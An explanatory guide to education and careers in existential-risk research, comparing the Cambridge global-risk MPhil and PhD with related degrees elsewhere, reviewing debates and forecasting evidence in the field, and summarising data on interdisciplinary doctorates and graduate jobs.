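*The need for a new narrative*, a paper for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), goes further and doubts that formal risk assessment suits global systemic threats at all. It argues that decision-makers should not trade existential risks off against other goals, and suggests a version of the precautionary principle, which holds that people should avoid a serious danger before they have proof of it. But precaution can't settle every case, because closing the ports might be a cautious response to the virus but a reckless one to the food shock.

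### Checking judgements about things that have never happened

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 30% of hundreds of such days. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way. Suppose one person puts the chance this century at 1% and another at 6%. If humanity survives, that will be the outcome both considered more likely, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare their estimates. Telling the estimates apart would take something like a hundred similar planets, where the first person would expect extinction on one and the second on six.

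Mitigation makes these methods even harder to check. If a horizon scan identifies a dangerous technology and governments ban it in time, the warning looks like a false alarm. A scan can also identify the right issue but get the date wrong. In 2017, CSER's first bioengineering scan placed adaptable vaccine technologies for new pandemics more than ten years away, but by 2020 developers were testing many Covid vaccines built on them. Scenarios aren't meant as forecasts, so one that never comes true may still have been useful.

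The evidence on more ordinary events is encouraging. Kemp and colleagues cite a review that found a long-running Delphi exercise on health care made accurate predictions on 14 of 18 issues. They also report that scans in conservation identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before these drew public attention. Sharing information between experts has improved the accuracy of Delphi-style forecasts, and IDEA has done well against prediction markets in early tests. This supports teaching students to score privately, discuss and score again. It doesn't show that a group using the same procedure could judge how likely an engineered pandemic is.

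The best evidence on forecasts of catastrophe comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They deliberated in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that would improve others' forecasts.

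The two groups still disagreed widely. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament was partly meant to test whether people who forecast the short run accurately hold particular views about the long run, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 near-term questions, on which the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall.

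So the early results give no good reason to prefer either group's figure for extinction. Even a clear winner might not have settled the matter. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are specific, with a deadline and an answer that anyone can verify, while real decisions are much messier. Superforecasters are also a tiny, self-selected minority. Hana should learn to make forecasts, because they force her to be clear and she can score the short-range ones. She should be suspicious of any estimate of the chance of extinction given to the nearest percentage point, including her own.

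### What a course should assume

When data can't show how large a risk is, estimates depend more on the researcher's assumptions. Beard and Torres describe three waves of research, each with its own assumptions and preferred methods. The waves overlap, and many researchers have worked in more than one.

The first wave began in the early 2000s with Bostrom and other transhumanists, who hoped that technology would let humanity become something much better. They studied dangers one cause at a time, and some used arguments from pure probability. In the "doomsday argument", for example, you treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion have been born. If the final total is 200 billion, you are near the middle, but if it is 100 trillion, you are among the first 0.1%, which would be very unlikely. By this reasoning, people underestimate the chance of early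 extinction. Researchers outside the field are mostly sceptical.

The second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Many of its members adopted longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the very large number of people who might live in the future. They favoured expected-value reasoning and judged causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 possible future people. On that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive.

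The third wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers study how whole systems fail and tend to worry more about harm to living people than about the loss of a vast future. One of them, Karin Kuhlemann, contrasts "sexy" risks, such as asteroids and rogue AI, with "unsexy" ones, such as soil erosion and water shortages, which build up slowly and don't belong to any single discipline. Beard and Torres place themselves in this wave, but they think researchers can learn from both longtermism and systems research.

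Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* with Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and they posted the first version in December 2021. They argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total well-being in the universe. Few people hold all three beliefs. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would.

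Cremer and Kemp object to the methods too. Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and researchers know least about these where the stakes are highest. If the future is valuable enough, even a tiny chance of saving it can outweigh anything else. They also say leading authors assume that nobody can stop a dangerous technology, although a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed research on weather modification for war. They worry most that a government, believing extinction is near, could justify mass surveillance or a pre-emptive attack. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions, study catastrophes separately from the ethics of the far future, and put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

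Some replies questioned whether the approach was dominant. One researcher who had come from public health had never felt drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism, and saw extinction as the extreme case of ordinary risk studies. Others defended an unusual moral outlook, arguing that if most institutions look after people alive today, it may be useful for a small community to specialise in the future. One reply applied the democratic argument to future people, who can't vote, and said that a view that ignores them also leaves out most of those affected. Some readers accepted part of the criticism, and one who recommended grants put less weight afterwards on the idea that technology is unstoppable.

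Cremer and Kemp also said that senior researchers had privately warned them that people who criticised leading figures could lose their funding, though Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified. A prominent member of the movement replied by offering to help fund more criticism. The exchange matters to students who hope to work in the field, because the same donors may later pay their salaries.

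Jehn and colleagues, who include Kemp, grouped the literature by shared references and found ten clusters, including AI, climate change and food security. Foundational texts and work on governance were most prominent until 2010, and research has spread more evenly since. But most clusters still cite the foundational texts, probably for their definitions. The replies therefore seem right that the field now covers much more than one philosophy, though its central term still seems to reflect one, as Cremer and Kemp argue.

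Each view implies a different reading list. A traditional one would start with Bostrom's papers and *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, then cover one hazard a week. Cremer and Kemp would want surveys of what the public values, histories of arms control and emergency powers, and methods from climate science and disaster research. Someone persuaded by the replies could keep the classics and add Cremer and Kemp, along with an essay on what living people owe future generations. Beard and Torres's account suggests reading all three waves in order, so that students can see which problem each was meant to solve.

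The last of these suits a mixed class best. CSER's first outline of the course drew on several waves, combining a familiar list of hazards with the language of drivers and multipliers. This helps both future civil servants, who need to know why a minister's adviser might care about 10^16 people, and future philosophers, who need to know how a port works. But the course would have only a few weeks for each wave, so Hana would probably read Bostrom's definition and the objections to it but not reach the mathematics behind either.

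## Other master's degrees that lead to the same work

A student who wants more mathematics than fits into the Cambridge year could study the economics of global risks in Toulouse. Others might do better studying disasters, AI governance or public policy. None of these degrees focuses mainly on existential risk, but each teaches something the field needs, and its first centres hired from many disciplines.

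### Measuring rare losses

Toulouse School of Economics offers a two-year master's in the Economics of Global Risks, taught in English. The first year covers general economics. In the second year, methods courses take up at least a third of the hours, and introductions to particular dangers, such as pandemics, cyberattacks and climate change, between a quarter and a third. Much of the rest is finance, insurance and the economics of decisions.

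Toulouse School of Economics listed a course on extreme risk among its compulsory courses for 2024–25. Such courses usually teach students to estimate the chance of events larger than almost any on record. For example, floods might cost a country more than €1 billion about once in ten years. Above that level, a loss ten times larger is 10^a times rarer, and the analyst has to estimate a from past floods. A flood costing more than €10 billion would then come about once a century if a is 1, and about once in a thousand years if a is 2.

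A hundred years of records would contain only about ten floods large enough to use. If the best estimate of a were 1.5, a rough 95% range would run from 0.6 to 2.4, so the €10 billion flood might come anywhere from once in 40 years to once in 2,500 years. An insurer has to set a price despite this uncertainty. Someone who has worked through a few cases like this will be skeptical of a precise figure for the risk of human extinction.

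Students finish with an internship or a dissertation lasting at least 16 weeks. The school expects insurers, banks, energy companies, central banks and public health authorities to be interested in its graduates. Its visiting teachers include a climate scientist and a deputy director general of France's central bank. A student would probably leave with better contacts in finance than in existential risk studies.

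Applicants need an economics degree to enter the first year. Some engineers and applied mathematicians can go straight into the second year, which might suit Hana if she is willing to catch up on economics. Applicants with a foreign degree must also take the GRE, an American standardised test, although the school sets no minimum score.

Students in 2025–26 paid €5,754 a year plus a student tax of €105, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Admissions*. The school's *TSE Master of Science* describes the degree that will replace the present one. People who start it in September 2027 can specialise in global risks from September 2028. Its fee will be €12,000 a year, but residents of the European Economic Area can get up to €11,500 a year off, depending on household income. Two years could therefore cost a resident with the full discount €1,000 and a student from outside the area €24,000.

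The school also advertises that 90% of graduates have jobs within six months. Nobody has graduated from the new degree yet, so the figure can only describe older programmes. It also doesn't show how many of those jobs relate to global risk.

### Disasters and the politics of risk

University College London (UCL) has a 12-month MSc in Risk, Disaster and Resilience, which covers natural hazards, technological failures, public health emergencies and violent conflict. TopUniversities' *Risk, Disaster and Resilience MSc 12 months Postgraduate Programme By UCL* lists fees of £16,800 for home students and £33,300 for international students.

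UCL students learn to quantify hazard, exposure and vulnerability with tools such as the fragility curve, a graph of how damage rises with the strength of a hazard. Suppose 200 electricity substations stand on a flood plain. A one-metre flood has a 5% chance each year and would disable 10% of them. A two-metre flood has a 1% chance and would disable 60%. The expected number of failures is 200 × (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.60) = 2.2 a year. The two-metre flood accounts for 1.2 of those, so a planner who prepares only for the one-metre flood ignores more than half of the expected failures.

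Hana's dissertation on hospitals without electricity would fit this degree at least as well as the Cambridge one, and she could make more use of her engineering. Someone who worries mainly about AI or nuclear war would find less here. In about 2021, an applicant comparing London courses for a career in security policy found that a UCL risk degree had more on space weather than on nuclear security. Admissions staff told a second applicant that the module they had asked about did not consider existential risk, but that a student could suggest it as a dissertation topic. The advertised content now includes violent conflict and technological failure, so the complaint is partly out of date, but the description still mentions neither AI nor nuclear weapons.

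Durham University approaches risk through politics. Its *MA Risk, Security and Politics* has 180 credits for 2026–27, including 60 for the dissertation. The core modules cover theories of risk, current research, the social side of risk and resilience, and leadership. According to Prospects' *Risk, Security and Politics*, a 15-credit research methods module teaches interviewing, participatory research, mapping and telling stories with data. That is useful training for running a foresight workshop, but it won't prepare students to estimate the chance of a flood causing €10 billion in damage.

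Durham students also study how governments use risk as a political tool. This bears directly on Cremer and Kemp's fear that a government could use the threat of extinction to justify mass surveillance. Students also take one of four optional modules, which are less relevant to the field and cover social policy and the politics of Europe, the Middle East and East Asia.

For the dissertation, students choose between a conventional research project and a vocational one, which combines research with a placement or collaboration at an outside organisation. Durham's partners provide projects, and the university helps students who would rather arrange their own. The vocational dissertation lets a future official or charity worker spend a third of the degree on a problem that an employer has, an option the Cambridge MPhil lacks.

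### AI governance and public policy

Cambridge also teaches a part-time Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society. According to Varsity's *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*, the first students were due to start in October 2021, and the timetable was designed for people with jobs. Students now spend four separate weeks in Cambridge and do the rest online. Those from overseas come as visitors, so they don't have to move to Britain.

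The part-time students get more scheduled teaching than the full-time MPhil students. The University of Cambridge puts each residential week at about 40 hours of contact time, or 160 hours in all, compared with 66 for the MPhil. They also write more, submitting the equivalent of 15,500 words for the four taught modules and then a 15,000-word dissertation, each worth 50%. Anyone who averages below 60 on the modules can't go on to the dissertation.

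The University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI* describes a syllabus that covers the history of AI, its ethics and its regulation. The ethics module has seven topics, including safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and how near-term and long-term problems relate. Stephen Cave, who directed the centre behind the degree, said at its launch that many risks from AI were "much more immediate than a robot revolt". A graduate should be able to compare two countries' AI laws and criticise a company's code of ethics, tasks that make up a large part of AI governance work. Someone who wants to do technical AI safety needs a degree in computer science or mathematics.

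The MSt is also one of the few courses here where applicants can estimate their chances of getting in. It has about 65 places and usually gets four applications for each, or roughly 260 in total. The deadline for the 2027 intake is 25 February, eleven weeks after the MPhil's, so people who discover the subject too late for the MPhil can still apply.

Public policy is the most general of these options. Hotcourses Abroad's *Study MPhil in Public Policy at University of Cambridge in the UK* describes Cambridge's nine-month course as mainly a professional degree for people who want leading roles in government, companies or charities. Students practise analysing and implementing policies. Existential risk may never come up in class, but students can choose it for their own work, as one student at King's College London did with a dissertation on AI policy.

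The table sets three of the alternatives beside the MPhil.

| | Global Risk and Resilience, Cambridge | Risk, Security and Politics, Durham | Economics of Global Risks, Toulouse | AI Ethics and Society, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core modules | Fundamentals and frontiers of global risk; futures methods | Theories of risk; new research; social dimensions; methods; leadership | Economics; econometrics; extreme risk; introductions to global risks | History of AI; ethics; governance; theories and methods |
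| Quantitative content | No compulsory statistics module | Some work with data in one methods module | At least a third of second-year hours on methods, mostly quantitative | Technical foundations of AI, but no compulsory statistics module |
| Length | 9 months, or 21 part-time | 12 months, or 24 part-time | 2 years | 22 months, part-time only |
| Tuition | Varies by course; overseas students pay £43,296 and £45,144 on two other Cambridge MPhils | £15,000 for UK students; £30,000 for international students | €12,000 a year on the new degree, or as little as €500 for some European residents | £24,894 for home students; £37,332 for overseas students (2025 entry, whole course) |
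| Placement or internship | None required | Optional, through the vocational dissertation | Internship, or a dissertation on the present programme | None required; most students have jobs |

Hotcourses Abroad's *Risk, Security and Politics MA* confirms Durham's international fee for October 2026, and the MSt figures come from the University of Cambridge. On top of tuition, someone who leaves a £35,000 job for nine months to study full-time gives up about £26,000 in salary before tax, while an MSt student can usually keep their job. The MSt may therefore be much cheaper for a mid-career applicant than a full-time course with the same fee.

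### A small field's contacts or a familiar credential

A specialised degree teaches students the terms their future colleagues use. Somebody hiring for a research centre like CSER knows what a risk multiplier is and may know the applicant's supervisor. A recruiter at a bank would probably have to look the course up, though the name of the university would help. Recruiters at banks already know what an economics degree is worth, but somebody hiring for a research centre may wonder whether an economist has ever thought about extinction risk.

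Anyone can learn the field's vocabulary without a degree by working through a reading list, as people on the informal route did for years. Contacts are harder to get this way because they depend on busy people answering emails. Statistics is also harder to learn alone, at least for people who need deadlines and somebody to mark their mistakes. The specialised degree is therefore useful mostly for its contacts, and less so for someone who already has them. An established degree makes more sense for someone who has no training in a research method or may need a job outside the field.

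The King's student joined the British civil service after the master's and said they could have done so without it. The degree probably put them one pay grade higher than they would have been otherwise, partly because they had plenty of time to apply for jobs and might otherwise have taken the first offer.

The graduate was still glad to have done the degree. They learned quantitative and qualitative research methods that they doubted they could have taught themselves, and found out that they could work in a think tank or do a PhD if they wanted to. Their main regret was about money. They discovered afterwards that the civil service will pay for an employee's master's if there is a reasonable business case, so it would probably have been more rational to join first.

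The applicant who had been unimpressed by UCL preferred King's because its war studies department paid more attention to human-made dangers. King's offered them a place on its MA in Science and International Security. By then they had been working for about six years, while most of the others at the open day had come straight from university. The applicant used LinkedIn to look up past students of the courses they were considering and found that many had gone into jobs more junior than their own. They turned the place down, took a job at an effective-altruism organisation, and later won a place on UCL's master's in computer science, which they expected to be useful for anything from information security to modelling pandemics.

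Two people's experiences can't show how well these degrees work in general, and both people already had good alternatives. A 21-year-old without a job might be encouraged by the same list of graduates' jobs. But the applicant's method is worth copying. A prospective student will learn more about where a course leads from an hour spent looking up recent graduates than from the careers paragraph in its prospectus, though graduates with disappointing jobs may be harder to find.

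The choice also depends on the student's background. Hana could go back to working on flood defences if nobody in the field hired her after the MPhil. A new philosophy graduate with the same interests would have less to fall back on. A master's in economics or public policy is probably safer for that person, who could still write a dissertation on existential risk and join a reading group to make contacts. The Toulouse degree would suit them only if they had enough economics and mathematics to get in.

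Anyone unsure whether they like the subject should find out before paying for any of these degrees. The applicant who turned down King's advised another to read some books on international relations, write a review of them and try an online coding course, which would cost less than a round of applications. Undergraduates at universities such as Stanford and Chicago have also been able to test their interest by taking a short course on human extinction as part of their degree. One course won't qualify them for a job, but it could save those who dislike the subject a year's fees.

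## Doctoral training: a dedicated PhD or an established discipline

People who want a research career usually take a doctorate, and since September 2026 they have been able to apply for one in global risk. CSER runs Cambridge's PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, which takes three to four years full-time or up to seven part-time. The older option is a PhD in an established discipline, such as philosophy, economics, computer science or public health, with a thesis on an existential-risk question.

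### The Cambridge PhD from application to thesis

Suppose Hana wants to keep studying hospitals without electricity after the MPhil. She first needs a supervisor. According to the University of Cambridge's *7 course(s) offered in the Institute for Technology and Humanity*, topics may include AI, climate, biosecurity, disasters, nuclear war and systemic risk, depending on who is available to supervise them.

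She also needs good marks. The University of Cambridge normally expects its own master's students to get a distinction in an MPhil by advanced study, or a pass in an MPhil by research. Applications for October 2027 close on 8 December 2026. If later years follow the same calendar, an MPhil student going straight on to the PhD has to apply within about ten weeks of starting the course, long before her dissertation is marked.

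In her first year Hana has a principal supervisor, at least one academic adviser and probably a second supervisor. The University of Cambridge describes the degree as entirely research, so she has no compulsory lectures. She goes to CSER's weekly work-in-progress seminars, and can sit in on MPhil modules if her supervisor and the teachers agree. If she needs more statistics, she has to arrange the training herself.

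All students begin on probation. In her third term, Hana submits a thesis plan, a record of her training and a 10,000-word piece of work, such as a draft chapter. Two assessors read these and question her in person. If she passes, she registers for the PhD and moves into the second year. Part-time students have the same review in their fourth or fifth term.

Hana spends the next two or three years on her research and presents some of it every year, either at a seminar or at the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. The University of Cambridge also encourages students on her PhD to organise seminars with students on the institute's two other PhDs, which are both about AI. Her finished thesis can be up to 80,000 words, almost seven times the length of her MPhil dissertation. Two examiners read it and then question her on the thesis and the general field around it. That field is less clearly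 defined for Hana than it would be for an economist, so she may not know whether to revise topics such as volcanoes.

### The first students and their funding

The first students will probably start on 1 October 2027, the earliest date on offer. The University of Cambridge's *4 courses offered in the Institute for Technology and Humanity* did not yet list the PhD in October 2025. Full-time students in the first intake should finish in 2030 or 2031, and part-time students could take until 2034. Cambridge predicts that graduates will be "uniquely qualified in the sector" and well placed for work in universities, governments, charities and consultancies, but nobody will know how employers treat the degree until the first students finish.

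According to the University of Cambridge's *Fees and Funding for PhDs*, applicants with a conditional offer must show that they have enough money for the whole course before the university will confirm their admission. The funding deadline for this PhD is 8 December 2026, even for students who start in January or April 2028. Students can apply for a place until 30 September 2027 for the January start and 13 January 2028 for the April start, so these later start dates mostly suit people who already have money from elsewhere.

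About 64% of doctoral students at the University of Cambridge had full funding in 2024–25. That figure covers every department, including laboratory sciences, where research grants often pay for students, so the rate on a new course in a small institute could be quite different.

### The same question in another department

Hana's question would become a different thesis in each discipline. An economist might work out how much a hospital should spend on fuel reserves for a blackout that may never come. A public health researcher might estimate how many dialysis patients would die each week without power. A computer scientist might study whether the software that controls the grid could recover from an attack, and a philosopher might ask whom doctors should save when only half the ventilators can run.

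At CSER she could combine two or three of these approaches, which would bring her closer to the problem a health minister would face. But she would have to learn each method mostly on her own, and each of her examiners might understand only half the thesis. A PhD in economics would probably begin with compulsory theory and statistics, which she could still use if her idea about hospitals failed.

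Hana could also take a PhD in an established discipline and stay connected to CSER. Researchers at its parent institute can supervise doctoral students through the departments they belong to, according to the University of Cambridge, and MPhil students can apply to continue with a relevant faculty. She might therefore earn a PhD in engineering or geography with a supervisor who works on global risk.

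Outside funders sometimes pay for disciplinary PhDs on related subjects. Durham University's *Christopher Moyes Memorial Foundation PhD Studentship* (2025) offered one student three and a half years of funding from a charitable foundation. It covered full home or overseas fees, visa costs, a living allowance in line with the national research councils' rate, and £5,000 a year for training and fieldwork. The student would join the geography department and have links to the university's hazard institute. The award was for people who might not otherwise afford a doctorate, and it favoured research relevant to poorer populations in the Global South.

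SENSS, a network of eight universities that funds social science students, pays a living allowance of £21,805 a year in 2026–27. At that rate, the student's living allowance would total about £76,000 over the whole period. With the research money, the student would have about £94,000 on top of fees.

LSHTM, London's postgraduate school of public health, has offered three funded PhDs on climate change and health security. Students choose from a list of topics and have supervisors at a university and at the UK Health Security Agency. They can do some of their research at the Met Office, the national weather service.

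Both schemes belong to neighbouring fields, so an applicant has to fit an existential-risk question into what the funder wants. Someone at Durham could perhaps study how a low-income country would feed itself if a volcanic eruption dimmed the sun for two years. A thesis on the moral value of future generations would fit neither scheme.

### What happened to people with interdisciplinary theses

Several large American studies give some idea of how risky a broad thesis is. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, examined 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018. All of them had gone on to tenure-track jobs, which can become permanent, at 355 universities. The researchers scored each paper from a person's doctoral years by the mix of fields in its references:

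score = 1 − Σ S_ij P_i P_j

P_i is the share of references from field i, and S_ij is the similarity between fields i and j, which is 1 for a field compared with itself. The sum runs over every pair of fields. A person's score is the median of their papers' scores.

In an invented example, Hana cites only engineering and public health, and the similarity between them is 0.2. She scores 0.3 if three-quarters of her references are to engineering, and 0.4 if half are.

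In four of the five broad fields, all but mathematics and computing, an increase of 0.1 was associated with 10.5% to 13.1% lower odds of a first job at a top-5% university. A 5% chance, for example, would fall to about 4.4%. Zheng and colleagues controlled for publications, advisers, PhD universities and other factors. The effect faded when they counted more universities as "top".

The penalty fell mainly on people who stayed in the field of their PhD, while those who moved to a department in another field faced little or none. One likely reason is that professors in top departments are more specialised and hire people whose work resembles theirs. Broad researchers don't seem to be worse. In biology and health, a score 0.1 higher went with about 0.74 more publications ten years after the doctorate at top-10% universities, and 0.28 more elsewhere.

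Everyone in that sample had a faculty job, so the sample can't show whether a broad thesis makes getting one harder. Lawrence (2024), in *A Multilevel Analysis to Examine Interdisciplinary Research Experience Among Doctoral Graduates*, looked at 28,928 people from a 2021 survey of new doctorates. An interdisciplinary dissertation made no statistically significant difference to a student's own chance of a faculty job on graduation. Graduates of universities where such dissertations were more common had a lower chance, though something else about those universities could explain this.

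The most worrying figures come from biomedicine. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) tracked 154,021 people who earned doctorates between 1970 and 2013, and counted a publishing career as over after five years without a paper. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop.

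That is a large difference, but it applies to an extreme group of about 1,500 people, and stopping isn't always a failure. Someone who left a university to run a health ministry's pandemic unit would count as having stopped, even though people in the field might welcome the move. Berkes and colleagues also found that researchers who began in one discipline tended to broaden later, which fits Baum's advice to combine a specialism with breadth.

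*Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes* (Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers from about 688,000 people who earned American doctorates between 2001 and 2016. Graduates whose dissertation had a second field expected or earned an average of $59,666 in the first year after the PhD, compared with $63,673 for the others. More of them took postdoctoral posts (48%, against 41%), which are temporary research jobs with fairly low pay. An earlier study, *Antecedents and near-term consequences for interdisciplinary dissertators* (Kniffin and Hanks, 2017), found a pay gap of $1,086, which almost vanished after accounting for postdoctoral posts.

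People who combined two closely related fields, such as civil and mechanical engineering, earned about $57,000 on average. Surprisingly, those who combined two distant fields earned more, averaging $63,547, almost as much as the specialists. Average earnings also varied by main field.

| Main field | One field only | Two distant fields |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | $48,200 | $51,500 |
| Life sciences | $52,900 | $57,700 |
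| Social sciences | $67,800 | $63,100 |
| Engineering | $75,100 | $68,900 |
| Computer science | $90,500 | $82,500 |

A philosopher who learns some computer science may therefore gain from it, while an engineer like Hana may lose several thousand dollars in her first year. But Kniffin and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of the thesis from differences in who chooses to write one.

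In the same survey, interdisciplinary and single-field students both spent about 6.9 years in graduate school, so a broad thesis did not delay graduation on average. But the graduates who took postdoctoral posts presumably waited longer for a permanent job, because those posts are fixed-term.

### How far the evidence applies to Cambridge

All these studies classify people by the content of their research, not the name of their degree. A graduate of an ordinary economics department would count as interdisciplinary if her thesis drew heavily on biology. The results are therefore a reason for caution about broad theses in any department, but they give little idea of how a recruiter will react to "Global Risk and Resilience" on a CV.

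The penalty could be larger for Cambridge's graduates. Economics departments need people to teach first-year economics, and an economist with a broad thesis can still do that. Very few universities have a department of global risk, so a Cambridge graduate who wants to teach will usually have to persuade a department in another field to hire her. People who changed fields did well in Zheng and colleagues' data, but the sample left out anyone who tried to change and never found a post.

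It could also be smaller, because many existential-risk jobs are outside top university departments. A centre like CSER, which hires from many disciplines, may favour candidates whose breadth would count against them in an economics department. There is especially little evidence on philosophers, because Zheng and colleagues excluded the arts and humanities and Berkes and colleagues studied only biomedicine.

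Someone who wants a university career should probably take a disciplinary PhD, ideally with a supervisor who works on global risk. The Cambridge PhD makes more sense for someone like Hana, who already has a profession and might be happy working in a risk institute or a ministry. It would be riskier for a new graduate without a specialism, at least until a few people have finished it and found jobs.

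### Whether a PhD takes too long

A student who starts a PhD in October 2027 is unlikely to finish before the autumn of 2030. If AI advances quickly, companies and governments may make the most important decisions about it before the thesis can influence them. The research may also go out of date, since a developer may withdraw an AI system before examiners read the chapter on how it behaves. Anyone who expects such rapid progress has a good reason to look for a job now.

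The main argument for a PhD despite this is that senior researchers are scarcer than beginners, and a doctorate is the usual first step towards becoming one. Suppose Hana would do one unit of useful work a year in a job. In a four-year PhD she would do half a unit a year, and afterwards two units a year because she could lead research. If her work stops mattering after five years, the job gives five units and the PhD route four. After six years the two are equal, and after 20 years the PhD route gives 34 units and the job 20.

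These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the PhD made her only 25% more productive than the job, she would need 12 years to break even. So two people who agree about how fast AI will advance can still disagree about whether Hana should take a PhD, because they disagree about how much she would learn.

The argument from scarcity is also weaker because Hana would not be a senior researcher when she graduated. She might need another five years before she could choose good questions for a whole team. Unless today's shortage lasts well into the 2030s, it is not a reason for her to start a PhD. An organisation that needs a senior person next year has to persuade one to move from another field.

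Long training costs the student money too. In *What's Another Year?*, Cheng (2021) constructed career paths for 156,089 people with American research doctorates. She found that longer doctorates and postdoctoral posts let scientists and engineers stay in intensive academic research, but significantly reduced their lifetime earnings. If Hana left a £35,000 job for the SENSS allowance, she would give up about £13,000 a year before tax.

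Someone who works on hospitals, volcanoes or arms control has less reason to hurry, because a good thesis will probably still be useful in 2031. A student who works on AI can reduce the risk by choosing a question that doesn't depend on one system and publishing chapters as articles along the way. She can also treat the first-year review as a chance to leave. By then she will have spent less than a year, and will know much more about whether she is good at research and how quickly her subject is changing.

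## Routes into finance, the civil service and think tanks

Many people with a master's degree in global risk will look for a job instead of starting a doctorate. Physics Today reported in June 2026 that the first Cambridge class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. They were moving into finance, the civil service, think tanks and other work, and some were interested in CSER's planned PhD.

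CSER doesn't seem to have published numbers for each sector. The magazine's description would be equally accurate if twelve students had gone into finance and one into a think tank, or the reverse. The article also came out before the students graduated, so some of the moves may still have been plans.

### When official figures will arrive

HESA, the UK's higher education statistics agency, runs the Graduate Outcomes survey about 15 months after graduates finish a course. According to the survey's *FAQs*, people who finished between May and July 2025 got their invitations in September 2026. On the same calendar, the first full-time MPhil students will get theirs in September 2027 and the part-time students a year later. HESA publishes results once a year, in late spring or early summer, so the first figures that include any of these students should come out around mid-2028.

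The class may be too small to appear in HESA's statistics. HESA's *Accessibility and clarity* explains that the agency rounds counts of people to the nearest five and withholds percentages based on fewer than 22.5 people. For HESA to publish percentages for the class, at least 23 of the 30 students (77%) would have to respond. Graduate Outcomes' *Results* reports 353,755 responses from 1,002,175 graduates in the latest survey, or about 35%. At that rate, ten or eleven of the students would respond.

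Suppose ten people reply, of whom four work in finance, three work in the civil service, two work in think tanks and one is doing a PhD. Rounded to the nearest five, the figures would be five, five, zero and zero, and a reader would conclude that nobody had gone into research.

Cambridge will have better information, because HESA gives each university its own graduates' individual answers. But a small number of replies would still be a problem. University of Bath guidance, for example, tells staff to use figures outside the university only if more than half of the group responded. CSER could write to all 30 people and ask what they are doing.

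Official records become less useful after 15 months. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Unemployment*, the government says it tracks graduates' earnings and employment after three and five years but not their occupations. Another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Graduates*, adds that the published figures cover the industries people join and move between. An analyst could perhaps see that a graduate had moved from a university into insurance, but not whether she worked on pandemics there.

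### Graduates of related degrees

Durham and UCL have taught risk for longer, and both advertise what some of their graduates do. Durham University's *Employability* lists jobs held by former geography postgraduates, including emergency management analysts, council resilience officers, trainee solicitors, teachers and people on the civil service's fast-track scheme. One became a research assistant at the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which is separate from CSER. *Employability* also lists nine firms under catastrophe modelling and reinsurance, so the insurance industry has probably hired from Durham repeatedly.

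The list has no dates or numbers, and some of its entries are old. It includes the insurer Catlin, which a rival bought in 2015, and the engineering firm URS, which AECOM bought in 2014. Durham University's *Careers and Employability* is more useful because it gives graduation years for three people. Alex Nwoko (2016) became a technical adviser at the humanitarian organisation iMMAP, Alice Cooper (2021) works with stakeholders at AECOM, and Lucy Charlesworth (2022) works on operational resilience at IBM. Cooper says the degree helps her understand flood modelling and explain it to people outside the field.

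UCL profiles Baljeet Kaur, who took its research master's in risk and disaster reduction and became a business continuity analyst at the chip designer Arm. According to Masters Compare, a course-listing site, others who took the degree went into consultancy, government bodies and academic publishing, and many continued studying.

All of these examples come from related degrees, and universities choose them to attract applicants, so someone who spent a year unemployed is unlikely to appear. They still show that employers outside the field will hire people with "risk" in the title of their degree. They also suggest that much of the work concerns floods, supply failures and ordinary emergencies, which is what these degrees mostly teach.

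The first Cambridge class looked for work in a weak graduate job market. Wonkhe, a higher education news site, reports that 57% of graduates in the latest survey were in full-time employment, down from 59%. It also says some applicants now use AI tools to apply for jobs automatically, which slows recruitment because employers receive so many passable applications. Times Higher Education's *Drop in graduate employment 'a cooling, not a collapse'* cites a separate poll of 5,000 recent graduates in which 20% had applied for more than 100 jobs. A master's student can therefore expect many rejections, even with a good degree.

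### Finance

Catastrophe modelling is the part of finance closest to what risk students learn. Modellers estimate how much a disaster would cost an insurer. They work for insurers, reinsurers (which insure insurers), brokers and specialist software firms.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses in a river town. A flood with a 1% chance each year would reach 200 of them and do £60,000 of damage to each, or £12 million in total. The insurer has agreed to pay the first £5 million, so a reinsurer would pay the other £7 million. This flood costs the reinsurer an average of £70,000 a year. The reinsurer has to charge more than that because it needs enough money to pay the full £7 million if the flood happens. A modeller repeats the calculation for thousands of simulated events and checks how much the answer changes if, for example, the address data are wrong.

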